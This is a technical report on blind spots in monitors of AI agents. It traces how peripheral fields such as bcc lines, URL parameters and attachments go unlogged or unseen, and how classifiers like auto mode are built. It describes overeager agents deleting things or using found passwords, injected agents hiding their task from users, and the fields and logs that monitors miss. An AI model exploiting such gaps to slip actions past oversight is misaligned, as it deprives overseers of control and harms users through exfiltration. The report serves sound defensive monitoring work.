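# Metadata and peripheral fields as blind spots for monitors of AI agents

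## The parts of an agent's action and how a monitor reads them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. At each turn it takes in the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call. The tool's output is added to the conversation, and the loop repeats. A tool call is a structured record of the tool's name and its arguments, which are named values such as a recipient, a file path, a web address or a shell command. The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which servers offer tools to language models. The sample call in its *Tools* (2026) has the name `get_weather` and one argument, a location. Other tools send email, edit files or change databases. An agent's text may persuade whoever reads it, but the agent needs a tool call to do any of these things. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that safe behaviour in a model's text does not carry over to its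 tool calls.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes two usual layers of defence for such systems. The first is the model's own safety training, which the paper calls brittle, and the second is a monitor. Here, a monitor means any person, program or model that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. Some monitors are guard models, which developers train specifically to monitor.

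Much of what a monitor might read consists of addresses, filenames, identifiers and settings rather than prose. A hurried reader, whether human or machine, may go straight to the prose. Whether monitors miss the other fields, and why, is an empirical question, and a single harmless email is enough to set it up.

### One email, field by field

Maria keeps the books for a small fruit farm. She asks her agent to send the September sales report to her colleague Tom. The agent finds the file, sends the email and writes back that Tom has the report. Nothing goes wrong in this example. The farm, the people and the values in the table are made up, but most of the fields follow real email tools for agents, mainly those documented in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* and Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)*.

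| Field | Value in the example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `send_email` | Whether the agent sends, drafts or deletes |
| `to` | `tom@orchard.example` | Who receives the report |
| `bcc` | empty | Who else receives it, without Tom's knowledge |
| `subject` | September sales report | What Tom sees before he opens the message |
| `body` | Hi Tom, here is the September report. The live version is at the link. | What Tom reads |
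| Link in the body | `reports.orchard.example/view?doc=september&from=maria` | Which site Tom's browser contacts, and what data that site receives |
| Attachment filename | `september-sales.pdf` | What Tom takes the file to be |
| Attachment content | a long run of encoded characters | What the file actually is |
| Transport headers | an access token for Maria's account; a content type | Whose mailbox the service acts on, and how the server interprets the request |

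Someone skimming this record will read the main content, which is the agent's closing message to Maria and the body of the email. Every other part that can carry data or instructions is a peripheral field. These fields are peripheral only in that readers pay them less attention. One wrong character in the `to` line can send the report to a stranger, even though the body is unchanged.

Email has this split too. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for how an email is laid out, divides a message into a header section and a body, and separates both from the envelope, which holds the information the mail system needs for delivery. Some header fields have effects that the body doesn't show. A Reply-To field redirects Tom's answer, and a Bcc field adds recipients whose addresses the others do not see. Under one of the three practices Resnick describes, the mail program deletes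 the Bcc line before sending, but the hidden recipients still get their copies. An auditor who later opened Tom's copy would find no sign of them, but could find them in the sender's tool call.

The `body` argument may not hold all the text the recipient sees. Google's tool accepts a plain-text `body` and a separate `htmlBody` for formatted text, and when a call contains both, the plain version is only the alternative. A monitor that reads only `body` could therefore be judging text that Tom never sees. Attachments are encoded in base64, which represents a file's bytes as ordinary characters, so the words inside a PDF are unreadable in the record until a program decodes them. Other arguments add text from elsewhere. One switch appends Maria's stored signature, and one identifier turns the draft into a reply that includes an older message.

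A tool's name also doesn't always reveal what the agent is doing. Microsoft's mail server has a tool that sends an existing draft and takes only the draft's ID as an argument. The call contains no recipient, subject or text, so a monitor would need the earlier call that created the draft. Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* describes a more general tool, `do_action`, which sends mail, copies items or moves them according to a path in its arguments. A log of tool names alone would show the same entry for sending an email and for moving one to another folder. Microsoft keeps the list fixed at ten tools and adds new functions as new paths.

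The part of the link after the question mark consists of parameters, small labelled values that travel to the website with the request. In Maria's link they name a document and a sender, which is ordinary. But OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that "a URL can carry more than a destination", and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. When the agent itself opens a link, or loads an image from one, it sends whatever is in the parameters to the website, even if no one writes or sends a message.

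The last row of the table covers what a person is least likely to look at. Transport headers accompany the request between computers. They include the access token, which determines whose mailbox the service will act on, so two calls with identical arguments but different tokens are different actions. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can also mark an argument to be copied into a header, so that machines along the network can route the request without reading its body. Every such machine can then see the copied value. The specification advises against marking passwords or personal data this way. Each request must also include metadata giving the protocol version and details of the client program, though the specification's sample requests omit it for brevity.

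The tool description also matters, though it is outside the call. This text comes with the tool, and the agent learns from it what the tool does and how to fill in its arguments. The agent has read it before Maria's email exists. Someone trying to explain an odd call may need the description as much as the call.

### How the same record turns harmful

Now suppose the sales report came from an outside supplier and its title contained an instruction to copy in a stranger. If the agent obeys, Maria is the victim of a prompt injection, in which an agent finds instructions in material it reads and follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. It attributes the problem to the models themselves, which enforce no security boundary between a developer's instructions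 and untrusted text in the same prompt.

The result is exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry that borrows its wording from a US government standard, defines as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". In Maria's case, the harmless and harmful records differ only by one address in `bcc`. The subject, the body, the attachment and the agent's note that Tom has the report are all the same. The attack came in through one peripheral field (a title) and sent the report out through another (a recipient), and a monitor might have caught it at either point.

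An agent under injection may well announce what it is about to do, in which case a monitor that reads only the agent's statements would be enough. Pramod and colleagues removed some of these statements from their benchmark by instructing the model that wrote their injection runs never to mention the injected task after completing it, so that the final report to the user would not reveal it.

### View, cadence and score

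Pramod and colleagues define a monitor precisely enough to locate a failure. They start from the trace, which is the ordered list of messages among the user, the agent and the tools. Each message has a sender, a receiver and some content. A monitor has three components.

The view, V, is the part of the trace that the monitor gets. The cadence, C, is the set of points in the trace at which the monitor judges what it has seen. The scoring function, f, turns what the monitor has seen at each of these points into a suspicion score, which was on a scale of 1 to 10 in the experiments. Whoever runs the monitor picks a threshold, and the first message whose score reaches it is the first flag.

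Maria's trace has four messages: her request, the agent's tool call, the tool's reply and the agent's closing note. The simplest monitor in the benchmark would get one agent message at a time and rate the action in it. Another gets the whole conversation so far and makes a judgement at every message, including those from the user and the tools. A third also gets the whole conversation so far but scores only what the agent does. Two monitors can therefore run on the same underlying model but differ in how much of the conversation they get and where they make judgements.

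The timing of a monitor's review is easy to overlook. A monitor that judges the second message before the tool runs can stop the email, but a reviewer who reads the same record that evening can only report that it was sent. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can get exfiltrated data back, so their main metric counts a flag only if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent carries out the goal.

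The same three parts describe monitors that involve no language model. A destination allow-list is a fixed list of the only places an agent may send data. The program that enforces it has a view limited to the addresses, checks every outgoing call, and gives a score of yes or no. It would have blocked the stranger in `bcc` if `bcc` had been among the addresses it checked. A person clicking "approve" is also a monitor, with the dialog box as the view. The Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that applications show tool inputs to the user before the call, to avoid exfiltration, and log tool use for audit.

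A monitor's false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Lowering the threshold for flagging an action reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Because harmful actions are rare in practice, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 emails are harmful, and a monitor has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It catches 8 of the harmful emails but also flags 99 harmless ones, so about one alarm in thirteen is real. This is why Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a fixed false-positive budget of at most 10%.

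Researchers can compare monitors without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, the probability that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One monitor in the benchmark, which judged the content of the whole conversation, had an AUC of 0.52 on prompt injection.

### Three ways to miss a field

This definition is limited for peripheral fields because a view can only select from the trace, where the content of each message is just a sequence of text. If the software that wrote the trace left out the `bcc` line, a monitor with "the whole conversation" in its view still does not have that line. This failure happens before V, C or f is involved.

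Maria's monitor could miss the stranger's address in three ways. The logging software may never have recorded it. The log may contain it, but the program that prepares the monitor's input may have left it out, perhaps to save space or because a summary seemed enough. Or the input may have included the full address, but the monitor gave it no weight. The third is the hardest to detect from outside, because the record of what the monitor received looks complete. There is some reason to think that a field's form affects how much weight a monitor gives it. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that four of five specialised guards flagged many more harmless actions when the same calls appeared as shell commands.

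For harm that is visible in one field only, the three steps multiply:

P(catch) = P(recorded) × P(shown, if recorded) × P(detected, if shown)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log captures the field in 90% of harmful actions, the monitor's input includes it in 80% of those, and the monitor recognises the problem in 90% of the cases where it has the field. The monitor then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 of the harmful actions and misses more than a third, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. A perfect monitor would raise the figure only to 0.72, while keeping the same monitor and always including the logged field in its input would raise it to 0.81.

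Multiplying the factors does not assume that the steps are independent, because each factor is conditional on the one before. The weaker assumption is that the evidence appears in "one field only". If the agent's prose also reveals what it is doing, the monitor has a second chance to catch it. If this second route works half the time (again an invented number) and independently of the first, the overall figure rises from 0.648 to about 0.82. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a logging program that drops one peripheral field probably drops several. The average also overstates the protection against an attacker who knows which fields the monitor never receives, since the attacker can use only those fields, for which the product is zero.

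The formula also helps in interpreting published results. A benchmark usually gives the monitor a complete file, so its detection rate estimates the last factor, and the people who designed the file have fixed the first two. A monitor can therefore score very well on a benchmark and do much worse when it depends on a real product's logs. If a monitor missed a strange URL that never reached it, the miss is not evidence against the monitor.

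Developers would want to know their coverage, meaning the extent to which they record, show to the monitor and test the fields that determine an action's effect. Low coverage of one field would not by itself establish a blind spot, since monitors also miss plenty in plain prose. Peripheral fields are a blind spot if they are less likely than the main content to be logged, shown to the monitor and noticed by it. The remedy depends on which of these steps fails. If the log lacks the field, developers need to change the logging software. If the monitor's input lacks it, they need to rewrite the program that assembles that input. A better monitor helps only if the monitor had the field and overlooked it.

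## Which fields of an agent's action are recorded by default

An agent's actions enter a log only if a program records them. Many such programs follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names and formats for telemetry, the data software emits about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with labelled values called attributes. One span might cover a call to a language model, and another the resulting tool call. Engineers use spans to find slow or failing steps. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, for example, opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. Finding the cause of such a delay requires names, times and counts, but rarely the address in a `bcc` line.

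### The span for a tool call

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each attribute a requirement level. Logging software must fill in a Required attribute, and must fill in a Conditionally Required one when its condition holds. It should normally fill in a Recommended attribute. It fills in an Opt-In attribute only if the user has turned that on. A tool call has these attributes:

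| Attribute | What it holds | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of operation, here `execute_tool` | Required |
| `error.type` | The class of error | Conditionally Required, if the call failed |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool's name | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | An identifier for this call | Recommended, if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Function, extension or datastore | Recommended, if available |
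| `gen_ai.tool.description` | The tool description | Recommended, if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Everything the agent passed to the tool | Opt-In |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Everything the tool sent back | Opt-In |

Duration needs no attribute because every span has a start and an end. Token counts, which measure how much text the model read and wrote, are Recommended on the span for the model call. The system instructions and the messages to and from the model are Opt-In on the same span. OpenTelemetry's sample message history includes a tool call with its arguments and the tool's reply, so a team that captures messages may record the arguments even with the arguments attribute turned off.

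These defaults leave out both the agent's messages and its tool-call arguments, so they do not favour prose over peripheral fields. One peripheral field, the description of the tool the agent used, is Recommended, which ranks it above the messages. The list of all available tools, with their descriptions, is Opt-In because it can be large. A default log would therefore omit any descriptions the agent read for tools it never called.

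The levels in the table come from the last edition before OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to their own repository, as it announces in *Moved*. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository still had no official release on August 21. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, an attribute list newer than the move, gives no requirement levels but still warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information. It now advises software to leave only optional properties out of the list of available tools by default, rather than omit the whole list. *Inside the LLM Call* says users get the full content of prompts, tool calls and tool results "when opted in". These sources are consistent with arguments being Opt-In, though a first release could still change the level.

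OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions and messages by default because they are sensitive and often large. Storing them can be expensive, regulations may restrict it, and an organisation may want to keep access to user data separate from access to operational data. An earlier edition, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, also cited privacy and size, including practical limits in programming languages and telemetry systems. OpenTelemetry recommends that teams who capture this content tune how their software batches and exports it to handle the volume.

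Size is a weak reason not to record many peripheral fields. An email address takes up a few dozen bytes, while an attachment may take up millions. But the convention puts all of a call's arguments into one attribute, so a team that wants to record recipients without attachments has to write its own filter. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference on the span. A monitor that receives only the span then needs permission to retrieve the content.

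### Maria's email in the log

Here is Maria's email from the previous section as it might appear under these conventions. "Content capture on" means her company has opted in to recording arguments, results and messages. The identifiers, times and counts are invented.

| Part of the record | Default settings | Content capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and tool | `execute_tool`, `send_email` | Same |
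| Tool description | Sends an email from the user's account | Same |
| Call ID | `call_7Q2` | Same |
| Start and duration | 09:14:31, 0.8 seconds | Same |
| Tokens for the model call | 1,240 in, 96 out | Same |
| `to` and `bcc` | Absent | `tom@orchard.example`; empty |
| `subject` and `body`, with the link | Absent | Present |
| Attachment filename and content | Absent | Present, though the software may shorten the content |
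| Tool's reply | Absent | Sent, with a message ID |
| Agent's closing note to Maria | Absent | Present |
| Transport headers | Absent | Absent |

By default, a harmless email and an otherwise identical one that secretly copies in a stranger leave the same record, apart from identifiers, times and perhaps a small difference in token counts. A monitor that works from this log therefore has no chance of seeing the `bcc` field. Turning on content capture records `bcc` but not the access token, because the tool span has no attribute for transport headers. Content capture also misses `bcc` when a call sends a stored draft by its ID.

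A monitor built into the agent's software doesn't need such a log, because it can read the call before it runs, whatever the telemetry settings. These settings matter most for reviews after the event and for alarms that run on exported data. The defaults also don't show how many organisations change them.

### Switches, limits and masked names

According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, exports telemetry through OpenTelemetry only after someone configures it. By default, the exported log records the length of a prompt but not its text, and the size of a tool's input but not the arguments. Unlike the general convention, it also replaces the name of any tool from a user-configured server with the placeholder `mcp_tool`. If Maria's email tool came from such a server, the default log wouldn't even show that the agent had sent an email. Copying in a stranger would make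 the input a few bytes larger, but a reviewer couldn't recognize the difference without knowing the expected size.

Separate settings restore different parts of the record:

| Setting | What it adds | Documented limit |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Prompts, and the agent's replies unless another setting excludes them | 60 KB per reply by default |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Real tool names, arguments and shell commands | 512 characters per argument value and about 4,000 in total; full shell commands have no limit |
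| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents, command output and some other tool results, on spans | 60 KB per attribute by default |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Requests to the model and its responses, with the model's extended thinking removed | 60 KB by default inside the log; none when Claude Code writes them to separate files |

If a company turns on only the first setting, `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS`, the log can have the bias this report is about. The log records what Maria typed and what the agent wrote back but omits tool calls, because the event for the agent's reply contains only text. It would look like a complete conversation, but it would contain no recipients, paths or web addresses except those mentioned in the messages.

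Even with tool details on, the log's contents depend on whether the user approves the call at the permission prompt. Claude Code includes the full arguments in the event for a finished call, but a refused call produces no such event. The refusal event includes a shell command, but for a tool from an MCP (Model Context Protocol) server it includes only the server and tool names. If Maria had spotted the stranger's address and clicked "no", these events would show that she refused an email but not who would have received it. The raw request and response bodies could supply the address.

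OpenTelemetry lets software shorten messages but sets no length, so each product picks its own. Anthropic gives the same limits of 512 and about 4,000 characters for Cowork, its agent for office work. Such limits do little harm to short fields like Maria's addresses, although the overall limit could affect a call with many arguments. Long web addresses are a bigger problem because their parameters come at the end. If the software keeps only the beginning, a reviewer can identify the website but not everything the agent sent to it.

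A reviewer can sometimes tell that logged text was cut. Claude Code records the size of the whole input, so a reviewer who sees a size of 20,000 bytes next to 4,000 logged characters knows that text is missing. When Claude Code shortens a tool's output, it adds a marker and the original length.

Sampling saves money by keeping only some spans and discarding the others entirely. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry lists only one attribute, the kind of operation, that software should supply before the sampling decision. The span's name should also contain the tool's name, so a sampling rule could keep the record of every email, but the recipient may not be available yet, so the rule could not reliably select every email to an unfamiliar address.

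Data missing from telemetry may still exist on the user's machine, where Claude Code keeps session transcripts for 30 days by default. An investigator who checks Maria's laptop before the transcripts expire may recover more from it than from the company's central log.

### Capture points

Besides telemetry from the agent's own software, records can come from hooks, tool gateways, network gateways and endpoint security software. A hook is a program that a coding tool runs at set moments, such as before or after a tool call. A tool gateway passes calls between the agent and remote tools. An ordinary network gateway handles all of a company's traffic, and endpoint security software monitors the operating system.

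| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own telemetry | Tool names and timing; arguments, results and messages if someone turns them on | Transport headers, and anything the settings exclude |
| Hook in a coding tool | Tool name, arguments, result, user and model | Fields the vendor does not pass on, and actions that trigger no hook |
| Tool gateway | Function name and arguments; in some products, results | Tools on the user's own machine, and the conversation behind the call |
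| Ordinary network gateway | The site contacted | Tool name, arguments and results inside encrypted traffic |
| Operating system | Processes, commands, files and connections | Which function of a tool server ran, with what arguments, and whether the agent or the user was acting |

Suppose Maria's email tool is a small program on her laptop. The agent starts it and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, which programs on the same machine can use to pass text to each other. Kovrr's *Inside the Tool Call, and Who Can See It* (2026) points out that this exchange never reaches a network interface, so a gateway cannot inspect it. Kovrr sells software that combines logs from several sources, so it has a commercial interest in such gaps, but this one follows from how the channel works. The operating system may show that the tool program started, but not that the agent called `send_email`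 or put an address in `bcc`.

The email still has to leave the laptop. When the tool program contacts the mail service, the network gateway may log a connection, but it is encrypted and goes to a service that the farm uses every day. Two outside parties have better records. The mail service has the list of recipients, and if the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the provider processed the arguments when the model wrote the call. Kovrr notes that large providers offer such records to enterprise customers, under their own retention terms. These records have the advantage that the agent did not write them.

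Hooks come closest to the call itself. Cursor's *Hooks*, the documentation for a widely used AI code editor, lists the tool's name and input among the fields that a hook receives before a call, and adds the output and duration afterwards. GitHub passes the tool name and arguments to hooks in the command-line version of its coding assistant, Copilot. But a hook gets only what the vendor sends it. In *Inconsistent Hook Payload*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user found that the chat window showed a readable description of each shell command, but the hook never received this description. A reply, apparently from Cursor staff, confirmed that hooks got only the command, its directory and its time limit. This gap is the opposite of the suspected blind spot, because the description was missing from the log while the command was recorded.

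A field can also be present but wrong. In *beforeMCPExecution command sends wrong info*, another user reported that after a Cursor update, the field for a tool server's command contained the server's label from a settings file instead. Even correctly recorded arguments may not be final, because Cursor lets a hook replace a tool's arguments before the call runs. A log made before the replacement would show what the agent asked for, which may differ from what the tool received.

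### Elastic's log of Cursor

Endpoint security tools at Elastic, a search and security software company, could not distinguish an agent's actions from a developer's, because both run under the developer's account in programs the developer started. Elastic therefore built its own log. Its *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that Cursor's hooks run when the agent executes a command, reads or edits a file, calls an MCP tool or starts another agent. The script writes one line per event to a local file, and software already on each machine sends the lines to a central database. In the two months after a rollout in May, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

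Elastic records the user, machine, tool name, command line, file path, MCP server, model and session. It says it does not log prompts, model responses or file contents. Leaving these out reassured its engineers that nobody would read their code or conversations, but it also means that a prompt injection would appear in the log only through the actions it caused.

These fields let Elastic answer questions it could not answer before. A search by file path finds the machines where an agent read a credential file. Another search found more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Elastic's earlier list included only the servers people remembered to mention. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the staff.

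The first version of the script stored Cursor's original data almost unchanged, several levels deep and in a different layout for each type of event. This kept everything but made dashboards miserable to build, so Elastic copied the fields it expected to search to the top level of each entry and kept the original under the label `raw`. The copied fields do not include an email's recipient. If Maria's agent ran in this setup, the stranger's address would at best be in `raw`, which the standard searches do not cover. It might be missing even there, depending on what the script keeps. Cursor's data after a tool call includes the tool's output, which may contain the text of a file. Elastic's promise to leave out file contents therefore implies that the script removes something from `raw`, but Elastic's post does not list what it removes.

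Some actions leave no log entry. Elastic's script approves every action before it tries to write the log, so a logging fault cannot delay an engineer, but it does leave an entry missing. During the rollout, the script silently failed to run if its path contained a space. Elastic also found that Cursor loaded the hook settings only at startup, so machines that seemed ready recorded nothing until someone restarted the program. Cursor's documentation now describes automatic reloading.

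Hooks capture even less when Cursor runs an agent in the cloud. They do not run during early read-only turns, and the hooks specific to MCP calls are never available. The general hook that runs after a tool call still works, but according to a user's report titled *afterMCPExecution return value is discarded, and postToolUse carries no MCP server identity*, it does not identify the MCP server. A log that relied on this hook could show that an agent called `send_email` but not which server provided the tool.

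A developer with administrator rights can remove Elastic's hooks, and on a Mac can edit the local file before the software sends it. Hooks that the company distributes through Cursor's console do not cover work done under a personal Cursor account. Elastic addresses these gaps by comparing the log with a separate inventory of installed agents and investigating any machine that is in use but sends no events.

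## Choosing which recorded fields an automated monitor sees

Once software has recorded an action, another program decides which fields to pass to the monitor. Anthropic has described this choice in detail for auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who get many of them stop paying close attention. Some developers turned the requests off. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an option between approving each action and turning the requests off, and made it the default on several plans in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the new default partly with a study in which auto mode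 caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers did.

The classifier that makes auto mode's decisions receives the arguments of a tool call but none of the agent's prose. This is the opposite of a monitor that tends to read the prose and skip the rest.

### From tool call to classifier

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A program on Anthropic's servers, called a probe, scans each tool result (a file, a web page or the output of a command) before the agent gets it. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe still passes it on, but adds a warning that reminds the agent to go by what the user asked for.

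The check on actions comes just before a tool runs, and many calls skip it. Without review, auto mode lets the agent read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, where the developer can inspect the changes later. Auto mode also follows any rules the user has set, such as always allowing a certain command. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files elsewhere. If Maria connected her email tool to Claude Code and had no rule for it, the classifier would review the `send_email` call.

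A user's allow rules can keep a command's arguments from reaching the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, but keeps narrow ones. Anthropic's settings documentation, *Configure auto mode*, warns that a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument, such as a path or option the rule didn't anticipate, without review. The `classifyAllShell` setting prevents this by sending every shell command to the classifier, which makes some commands slower.

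For the calls it does review, the classifier gets only part of the record. A shell call in Claude Code has one field for the command and another for a short description that the agent writes. In an example from Anthropic's documentation on hooks, the command is `npm test` and the description is "Run test suite". Auto mode passes on the command and removes the description. An agent could write the same three words next to any command. (This is not the tool description, which comes with the tool.)

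The first five rows below follow the March design. The last two come from Anthropic's *Permission modes*, which documents later versions.

| Part of the session | Does the classifier get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | They show what the user authorised |
| Commands and other executable arguments | Yes | They determine what the action does |
| Agent's prose | No | It could talk the classifier into a bad decision |
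| Tool-call descriptions | No | The agent writes these too |
| Tool results | No | Hostile instructions arrive in them |
| File reads and searches | No | They change nothing |
| Project instructions in a file called `CLAUDE.md` | Yes | They may contain rules for the agent |

Suppose again that a supplier's report told Maria's agent to copy in a stranger. The classifier would get Maria's request to send the report to Tom, followed by a call with a second address in `bcc`. It wouldn't get the report's title or any explanation the agent gave for the extra recipient. It could still catch the problem, because Maria never asked for a second recipient.

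A monitor that sees only the tool's name cannot distinguish between two calls to the same tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example in which the user's task requires the agent to update the amount of a rent payment, but the agent also encounters a planted instruction to redirect a different payment to a stranger's account. Both actions use the same tool, so a defence that relies on tool names must allow both or block both. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including auto mode, on many such calls and found that they differed widely in how many unnecessary calls they would have allowed.

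The user sees less of a blocked action than the classifier does. Claude Code's list of recent denials identifies a shell command by the agent's description of it, a field that auto mode withholds from the classifier. To read the command itself, the user has to find the call in the conversation or set up a hook that captures it.

### Two stages with the same view

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only if it flags the action does the second stage begin, in which it reasons about the same input before it decides. In March, Anthropic reported how each stage performed on three sets of actions:

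| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | Harmful actions missed, in 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed, in 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. For example, it might delete something that was in its way or use a password it happened to find.

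Out of every 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 850 and the full system would block 40. But the second stage also releases some harmful actions that the first stage had stopped, which raises the number of misses in the exfiltration test from 18 to 57. Both stages get the same fields, so this difference comes entirely from how the classifier judges them. In Pramod and colleagues' terms, the view stays the same while the scoring function changes.

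The 17% is less certain than the other figures. It amounts to about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the sample from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked. If people overlook peripheral fields, harm that appears only in those fields is probably rare in this sample.

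Some of the synthetic exfiltration attempts put credentials in URLs, and others sent data to untrusted destinations. Many were disguised. Anthropic gives one miss rate for the whole set, so the results don't show how well the classifier handles URLs. But a classifier that ignored arguments could hardly have caught 94% of the attempts, because it saw little besides those arguments and the user's messages.

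In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a shared project), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

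Whether a user has consented to a command also depends on the command's arguments. Under the current rules, a user who says "you can force-push" has not authorised anything, because the message has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. The classifier must then compare the branch in the message with the branch in the command. If it misreads a field, the resulting error could look like a misjudgment of consent. Anthropic's short account of the misses doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

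### Reasons to show a monitor less

Anthropic had two reasons to think that giving a monitor more information could make it perform worse. An agent that has reasoned its way to a bad action can produce a persuasive argument for it, such as that the user implicitly approved it earlier. Tool results can also contain instructions from an attacker, which might influence the monitor just as they influenced the agent.

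Anthropic also tested the classifier with different parts of the transcript. When it saw the agent's messages and the tool results in addition to the user's messages and tool calls, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its own decision. When it saw only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no error rates for these alternatives. It reports only the combined effect of adding the agent's messages and the tool results, so either one might account for most of the decline. With about 50 test cases, a few changed decisions could produce a visible drop. The comparison supports Anthropic's choice for this classifier, but it is weak evidence that monitors in general do better when they see less.

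Google made a similar choice for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that can veto each action the agent proposes. The critic gets only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text from a malicious page can't reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject actions. The article gives no error rates, so it doesn't test this reasoning.

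In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an automated reviewer takes over from the user when the agent asks to do something outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts through read-only actions, but it rarely does.

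*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests in a sample from OpenAI staff. Comparing these figures with Anthropic's can't show which set of visible fields works better, because Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real incidents, while OpenAI's 9.7% comes from synthetic actions. OpenAI's reviewer also judges only requests to leave the sandbox.

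Even a test of both products on the same attacks doesn't settle the matter, because most of the difference in results came from the agents. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without any reviewer, the average success rate was 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to catch, while Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

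### The origin of a value

A classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found the name by searching for the user's jobs, or it may have made it up, and the call looks the same in both cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding tool results gives better protection against injection.

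Maria could run into the same problem. Suppose she asks her agent to send the report to everyone Tom listed in his last message. The agent reads the message and fills in three correct addresses. The classifier receives the whole `to` field but can't check the addresses, because it gets neither Tom's message nor any sign that the agent opened it. It would have the same difficulty if one of the addresses belonged to a stranger.

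Later versions of auto mode let a company restore some of this information. After a tool runs, a hook can attach a note in a field called `classifierContext`, which the classifier treats as coming from the application. Maria's company could use it to state that all three addresses are in its staff directory. But a hook that copied Tom's message into the note would bring back the text that Anthropic removed.

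The classifier also depends on a correct label for who wrote each message. When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in the task looks user-authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user requested. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case something that agent read during the task misled it.

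### Facts outside the tool call

Sometimes a monitor can see all of an action's arguments and still not be able to tell what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `make clean && make` to remove old build files and rebuild a program. What `make clean` deletes depends on a file in the project folder. In one folder it removes only files that the next build will recreate, while in another it removes the source code and the project's history. A monitor that sees only the command can't distinguish these cases.

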